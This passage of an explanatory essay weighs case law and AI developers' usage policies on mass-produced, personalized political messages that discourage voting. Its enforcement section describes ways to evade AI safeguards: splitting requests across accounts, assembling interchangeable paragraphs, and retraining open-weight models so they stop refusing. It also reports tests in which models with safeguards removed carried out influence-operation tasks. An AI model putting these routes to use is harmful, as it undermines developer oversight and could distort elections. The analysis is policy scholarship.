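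The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, under a separate law that forbids callers to fake their number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer over the message itself, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. The Democratic National Committee had refused to recognize the state's primary because it was earlier than the party's rules allowed, and Biden's name wasn't on the ballot. Kramer argued that the vote was only a straw poll, so the suppression law didn't apply, and that Biden wasn't a candidate in it. The jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The verdict came without reasons, so it doesn't show whether the jurors accepted these arguments or had other doubts.

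One case can't show that rules about method work better than rules about content. The jury, unlike the FCC, needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the primary had an unusual status. Still, it's easier to prove that a voice is artificial or a phone number is false than to prove what a message was meant to make voters do. The FCC did have to find a harmful purpose before it could fine Kramer, but it didn't have to show that he had kept anyone from voting.

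### Public records in one file

The best judicial support for the idea that a total can differ from its parts comes from a dispute over a criminal record. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for Charles Medico's record. Pennsylvania's crime commission had said that organized crime figures dominated his family's company, which had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI refused the request, although the journalists wanted only information that was already public, such as arrests and convictions on file in courthouses and police stations.

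In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled for the government in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. It held that Medico's record fell under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for law enforcement records whose release could unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It said that a compilation can affect privacy more than the separate items in it do combined.

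The Court relied on how hard it was to search the records. Medico's arrests, if he had any, were public, but finding them all would have taken so much work that he enjoyed what the government called "practical obscurity". No law had promised him that obscurity, and a central computer file could have ended it. Voters have had a similar protection, because until recently a campaign needed a large staff to write millions of different letters. The case supports taking such accidental protections seriously when a machine removes them.

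The ruling doesn't imply that a campaign has to preserve them. The Court was interpreting a statute about what the government must disclose, and a footnote distinguishes that question from whether the Constitution protects someone's privacy. The footnote also cites an earlier case, in which the Court held that the Constitution barred a state from punishing the publication of a rape victim's name taken from public records. A campaign is more like a newspaper than like the FBI, and a newspaper that had pieced together Medico's record itself would have had a strong claim to publish it.

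The decision also applies more to Denise's file than to the letters. Her job, her voting history and her old posts might each be easy to find, but a file that combines them lets a stranger know her much better than any one of them alone. That is a reason to restrict such files even if the campaign uses them only to encourage people to vote. The letters don't combine this way, because Denise receives only one and the other 4,999,999 reveal nothing more about her.

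### Tracking phones

Cost and completeness mattered even more in *Carpenter v. United States*. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter's phone at 12,898 points over 127 days, about 101 a day. In 2018, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that collecting even seven days of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the police generally need a warrant.

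The police had long been free to watch where people went in public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court allowed them to put a beeper in a car to help follow it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. But tailing someone for weeks was difficult and expensive, so the police rarely did it, and people could reasonably assume that nobody was recording everywhere they went. Phone records removed that protection because they were cheap to obtain, covered almost everywhere the phone's owner went, and let the police trace the past movements of someone they hadn't suspected at the time. Chief Justice John Roberts, in a passage quoted by The New Republic, also stressed that phone companies collect the records automatically and that people can't avoid this.

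*Carpenter* seems to support the aggregate-effect argument, because each observation might be permissible while the total is not, and a fall in cost makes the total possible. But a more recent decision, *Chatrie v. United States*, makes quantity look less important. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to get location data from Google on phones near the scene, and obtained two hours of data on Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours revealed too little about him to count as a search.

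The Supreme Court (2026) disagreed, saying it had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far". NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the case as moving from days or months of data to a few hours. What troubled the Court was that the government could reach into a store of people's past movements and choose the hours it wanted. Taking only two of them did little to reduce that power. (The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.)

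The Court also worried about where to draw the line. If the police could take six hours of data without a warrant, could they take the hours from 6 a.m. to noon and then ask for another six from 12:30? A critic of the letters would have the same difficulty saying which letter was the first wrong one. The Court avoided the problem by treating even a small use of the technique as a search. The same solution in campaigning would make a single AI-written letter as suspect as five million, and most critics would not want to go that far.

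Another difference is that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government. When a court expands protection against searches, the police can still apply for a warrant if they have a good reason to search. A law against the letters would restrict campaigns, which have free speech rights, and give the government more power over political speech.

The harm is different too. A search invades someone's privacy even if the police find nothing useful, and a sound truck disturbs even the people it doesn't persuade. A letter that Denise reads and rejects may do her no harm. The complaint against the letters is about lost votes, which the Court wasn't considering when it ruled on loudspeakers, robocalls, criminal records or phone tracking.

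### Why courts accept limits on manner

The speech cases distinguish content from manner. If a law treats speech differently based on its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. A law that limits only the time, place or manner of speech faces an easier test. Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that scholars often cite *Kovacs* as an example of such a limit. A city can restrict loud sound trucks, but a ban on sound trucks that carry political messages would depend on content, even if it treated every political view alike.

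The main reason for the distinction is distrust of officials. A mayor who can ban messages for what they say can silence only his critics, but a ban on all loudspeakers silences his supporters too. In *Kovacs*, Justice Felix Frankfurter was willing to let legislatures restrict sound trucks severely, as long as they didn't choose which ideas people could express noisily. A year earlier, in *Saia v. New York*, the Court had struck down an ordinance that let a police chief decide who could use a loudspeaker. Rules about manner can still favor one side, as Black warned, but they make favoritism harder.

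The content-only view holds that only content can make a message illegitimate, but American courts are less willing to let the government judge a message's content than anything else about it. The two positions are compatible, since a lawful message can still be illegitimate. But someone who defends the letters by appealing to free speech law has to accept all of that law, including rules that restrict legitimate messages because of how they are sent.

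Those rules also have limits. A cap on the number of letters a campaign could send would probably fail, as the spending caps in *Buckley* did, and a law against letters that discourage voting would be content-based. Congress might require consent for all machine-written political letters, as it does for calls with artificial voices. But it would have to justify the rule on grounds other than intrusion, and the rule would also block AI-written reminders to vote. If Congress exempted the reminders, it would repeat the mistake it made when it exempted calls collecting government debts.

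## What do today's rules for AI political messaging forbid?

American law would probably let the rival campaign send its letters, but the campaign also needs an AI system to write them and some way to deliver them. The companies that provide these have their own rules, and European law restricts political messages in ways that American law doesn't. These rules differ mainly in what makes them apply, which can be a message's content, its purpose, the number sent, how closely each is tailored to its reader, or what the sender fails to disclose.

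We can compare these rules by applying them to a hypothetical campaign that wants to send a million messages to its opponent's supporters. An AI system writes each message individually. Every message is accurate and ends with the conclusion that neither candidate deserves the reader's vote.

### OpenAI's two bans

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its products for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, narrows the ban on campaigning to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and data analysis, and to draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver.

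The help page doesn't narrow the ban on demobilization, and neither document defines the term. Ordinary advocacy therefore breaks OpenAI's rules only when it is "scaled", while an attempt to discourage voting seems to break them because of its purpose, even if it reaches only one person. A volunteer may ask ChatGPT to improve his case for a candidate before he knocks on Denise's door, but he probably violates the policy if he asks it to improve his case for not voting.

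The broad reading of the policy fits the evidence better than a narrower one, in which it covers only discouragement that manipulates or deceives people, exploits their vulnerabilities or interferes with their rights. The policy does list demobilization among ways to do these things, but the same list bans deceit separately, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that the company acts when someone uses its tools to "discourage participation", without mentioning lies. However, the broad reading would also cover an activist who wants help calling for a boycott of a rigged election.

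"Scaled" is a slightly misleading word for what the other ban covers, because OpenAI mostly restricts automation and personalization, where software produces or adapts what each voter receives and no person has to deliver it. OpenAI gives no number of messages. Its examples of forbidden uses include campaign emails and texts, personalized ads, chatbots that talk to voters, and deciding which voter should get which message. A candidate may still read an AI-drafted speech to 20 million television viewers, and volunteers may recite an AI-drafted script on a million doorsteps, so the permitted uses can reach far more people than the forbidden ones.

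This also helps explain why OpenAI forbids individualized messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The company doesn't give a reason, but one person can approve messages far faster than write them, so a campaign that had to review every message would still save most of the labor. With a script, a volunteer still has to go to every door, and any volunteer can refuse or talk to a journalist.

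Each ban makes up for weaknesses in the other. If a campaign asks for an attack on Denise's candidate, OpenAI can't tell from the request whether the campaign hopes to win her over or keep her home. But if the campaign asks for a separate attack for each of a million voters, the ban on scaled messaging applies whatever the campaign's purpose. The million messages in the test case seem to break both rules, because they argue against two candidates and discourage voting.

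OpenAI gives different reasons for the two bans. It says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This reason supports a temporary rule and doesn't imply that mass-produced campaign messages are wrong in themselves. An earlier OpenAI blog post, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, said the company was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. OpenAI's focus on scale predates that post. Kim Malfacini, an OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools but "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here", as quoted in a forum thread, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*.

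The demobilization ban falls under a more permanent principle, that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities. This principle is a good reason to forbid threats and tricks, but a weaker one to forbid an honest argument for abstaining, because such an argument leaves Denise as free to decide as she was before.

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that its systems now produce a cartoon-style illustration instead of a photorealistic one when someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting. OpenAI wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an invented scene for evidence, while leaving room for social commentary. A realistic picture of armed men outside a polling station could frighten Denise into staying home, and a cartoon of the same scene is less likely to. The change addresses false belief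 rather than discouragement itself. OpenAI adds that its ban on demobilization still applies to cartoons, so the same drawing can be acceptable as satire and forbidden as part of an effort to lower turnout.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to ban all campaign content and lobbying. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said the ban had also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the company would restrict only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting".

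The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. It no longer includes a general ban on targeting voters with personalized messages. It forbids efforts to suppress turnout or discourage participation only when they work "through deception or intimidation". The million messages involve neither, so this rule permits them.

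Two other rules could still prohibit them. Anthropic forbids automated messages to voters "at scale that conceal their artificial origin", and it forbids hiding who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion. Under these rules, the number of messages matters only if the sender also conceals something. It isn't clear whether a letter that never mentions AI "conceals" its origin, so a cautious campaign would disclose that it used AI.

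The source of the campaign's data could matter too. In a section on surveillance, Anthropic prohibits targeting people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, including by analyzing data that someone has already collected. Read literally, that could cover a letter built from Denise's old posts about hospital staffing, but it wouldn't cover one based on a survey she agreed to fill in for the campaign.

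Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is more permissive. It bans misleading claims about democratic processes made "in order to deceive" and false claims that a human alone created something. It has no rule about campaigning, discouraging voters or the number of political messages. In September, Google vice president Laurie Richardson wrote in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) that Google prohibits content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote, and that it is adding protections against misleading election images. None of these rules apply to the million messages unless they are falsely presented as written by a human.

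Google and Anthropic also forbid spam. Neither policy defines it, and a million unsolicited emails might qualify regardless of their content, even if they only reminded people to vote.

### Meta's advertising rules

Meta is relevant here mainly because it delivers messages. Its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* says that ads in the United States and five other countries "must not discourage people from voting". The rule has no exception for true statements, and it applies regardless of the number of ads.

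Meta's rule is stricter than American election law but easy to avoid. The Russian advertisement that urged Black Americans to boycott the 2016 election would break it by its wording alone. The Trump campaign's attacks on Hillary Clinton that year would probably not, because they gave her supporters reasons to dislike her without mentioning turnout. To judge ads by the sponsor's purpose, Meta would have to investigate campaigns' motives, but in practice a reviewer can look only at the ad and perhaps its audience. The million messages fall between these examples, but "neither candidate deserves your vote" is close enough to an open call to abstain that Meta could reasonably reject it.

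The rule covers advertising. For ordinary posts, Meta (2026) describes policies against voter interference, election violence and false information about when, where and how to vote. A post that sincerely argues for abstaining doesn't obviously violate any of them.

Meta requires political advertisers to verify who they are and state who paid, and it keeps their ads in a public archive for seven years. Advertisers have to disclose AI use only for realistic images, video or audio that depict invented people or events, or show a real person saying or doing something they didn't. The million messages would therefore need no AI label if they were plain text, even if an AI system had written every word of each one to suit its reader.

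Meta's ban on new political ads in the last week of an American campaign could limit personalization, though. Meta blocks them because there may not be time to contest new claims, but it lets ads that have already been shown at least once continue. A campaign could therefore keep running an existing attack ad until election day, but presumably couldn't run a new version for each voter that week.

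### The European advertising regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) governs what sponsors disclose and how they use personal data, but not the content of advertisements. The European Commission says the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads distributed in the EU wherever the sponsor is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) explains.

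An ad counts as political if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election or "voting behaviour". An outside group's call to abstain would qualify even if it named no candidate. Authorities have to judge what an ad was designed to do from observable features, including its sponsor, wording, timing and audience, and can't infer it only from what happened afterwards. People who express political views in a personal capacity fall outside the regulation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

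Every political ad must carry a clear label. *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists what the public must be able to find out about each ad, including its sponsor, the election it concerns, its cost and whether the sponsor used targeting. If the "Do So!" campaign in Trinidad had met these requirements, it could not have passed as a youth protest.

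The limits on targeting matter more for the million messages. The regulation describes targeting as using personal data to address an ad only to certain people, or to exclude them, "usually with tailored content". According to EUbusiness, advertisers may do this online only with data they collected from the person concerned, who must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. They also may not use sensitive data, such as data revealing racial origin or political opinions, for profiling.

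This makes demobilization much harder, although the regulation wasn't written specifically to prevent it. A campaign that wants to keep its opponent's supporters at home first has to identify them, and it can't use profiles of people's political opinions to do that. It also can't buy a file of Denise's posts, because she didn't give them to the campaign. Few people would agree to let a party use their data to talk them out of voting. A party can more easily get consent from its own supporters, so the rule restricts discouragement more than encouragement, even though it applies to both.

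The regulation has also affected political ads that aren't targeted. Meta no longer accepts political, electoral or social issue ads in the EU, except voting information from election authorities, and Google announced in 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads there too. So on the largest platforms, a party can't buy even an untargeted, fully labeled ad that asks people to vote. Campaigns can still use ordinary posts and email, where AI cuts their costs more than it does in paid advertising.

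### The EU AI Act

Two provisions of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bear on the million messages. Since February 2025, one has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if the technique seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A truthful letter that gives Denise reasons would be hard to fit into that definition. A system that waited until she was exhausted and then exploited her weariness with politics would fit it better, but someone would still have to show that losing her vote is a significant harm.

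The Act's other provision classes AI systems as "high-risk" if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to assess risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. A system built to write the million messages would probably count as high-risk, and so would one built to write reminders to vote for a particular party. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

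### American state laws

AllMind AI's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that 28 states have laws on AI in political advertising and that there is no federal regulation. The state laws mostly concern deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio that show people doing or saying things they never did. Some require a label, and others prohibit deceptive fakes close to an election. A truthful letter falls outside such laws even if an AI system wrote all of it. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a federal bill that OpenAI supports, would also cover only materially deceptive content about federal candidates.

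Courts have been skeptical even of laws against deepfakes. California passed two in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody Kamala Harris campaign video that imitated her voice. One law let people sue over deceptive AI content about elections, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down both in August 2025. He held that the law allowing lawsuits violated the First Amendment, and that the platform law conflicted with the federal law protecting platforms from liability for their users' posts.

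The decision came from one trial court, so it doesn't bind judges in other states. But if California can't ban a deceptive video based on its content, a state would have an even harder time banning honest letters for discouraging voting.

### Changing one feature at a time

The million messages combine large numbers with personalization. The table compares four ways a campaign could send the same argument, to show which of these matters under the rules. In all four, the text is true, the campaign uses AI to write it, and the messages don't count as spam. The campaign discloses the sponsor and the use of AI in every column except the last. The Meta row covers ads in the United States, and the European Union row covers online advertising under the 2024 regulation.

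| Rules | One message | A million identical messages | A million personalized messages | Personalized, with sponsor and AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, depending on the data | Banned |
| Google | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if they claim a human author |
| Meta | Probably banned | Probably banned | Probably banned | Banned |
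| European Union | Allowed if labeled | Allowed if labeled | Needs consent and no sensitive profiling | Banned |

Sending a million identical messages instead of one changes very little. OpenAI probably prohibits even the single message, and its ban on scaled messaging only makes the prohibition more certain. Personalization makes a clear difference only in the European Union, where the objection is to using people's data without permission. Hiding the source makes the most difference to the companies and governments that would otherwise allow the messages.

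The result is different for ordinary advocacy, such as an attack on Denise's candidate that doesn't mention abstaining. OpenAI would let a volunteer use the attack as a doorstep script but would not let a campaign email a million versions of it. Meta would probably accept it as an ad. The attack might keep just as many people home as the open call to abstain.

### Enforcement

A rule in a usage policy has little effect if the AI system writes the message anyway. Around the 2024 election, the Mozilla Foundation took about five minutes to produce personalized campaign ads with an ordinary paid ChatGPT account, though OpenAI's policy appeared to forbid this. OpenAI says its detection and enforcement have improved since 2024, but its statement on the 2026 elections gives no success rate.

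Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports tests of two models on 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the rates fell to 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet. Failure rates of 6 to 10 percent are a real weakness because a determined user can keep trying, although Anthropic also monitors accounts for abuse.

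We can learn little from these results about lawful demobilization. Anthropic counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request, and its policy forbids discouraging voters only when this is done through deception or intimidation. A model might therefore lose marks for refusing to write a truthful argument for abstaining, and a model that would write all million messages could get a perfect score.

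OpenAI's rules are harder to enforce against a single user than against a large operation. One request for a persuasive paragraph looks the same whether a student or a campaign sends it. OpenAI can more easily notice a million similar requests from one account, even without knowing the sender's purpose. A campaign could spread the requests over many accounts, or ask for a few hundred interchangeable paragraphs and use its own software to combine them. The second method would still break OpenAI's rules, but the company might see only a modest amount of writing.

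A campaign can also choose another supplier. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had no clear election policy. Meta's election plan included no safeguards for its own AI models. The terms of use for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, but that ban doesn't cover honestly discouraging people from voting.

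A developer's policy has much less force over a downloadable (or "open-weight") model, because a campaign can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the requests and has no account to suspend. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much depends on safeguards. The company asked its newest models at the time to plan and run influence operations on their own, which is far harder than writing a short, truthful letter. The models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed more than half, though they would still have needed substantial human direction in practice.

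Rules about delivery still apply when the developer no longer controls the model. Meta can reject an ad regardless of what software wrote it, and the EU's limits on targeting bind the sponsor. Neither would stop an American campaign from writing the million messages with an open-weight model and emailing them.
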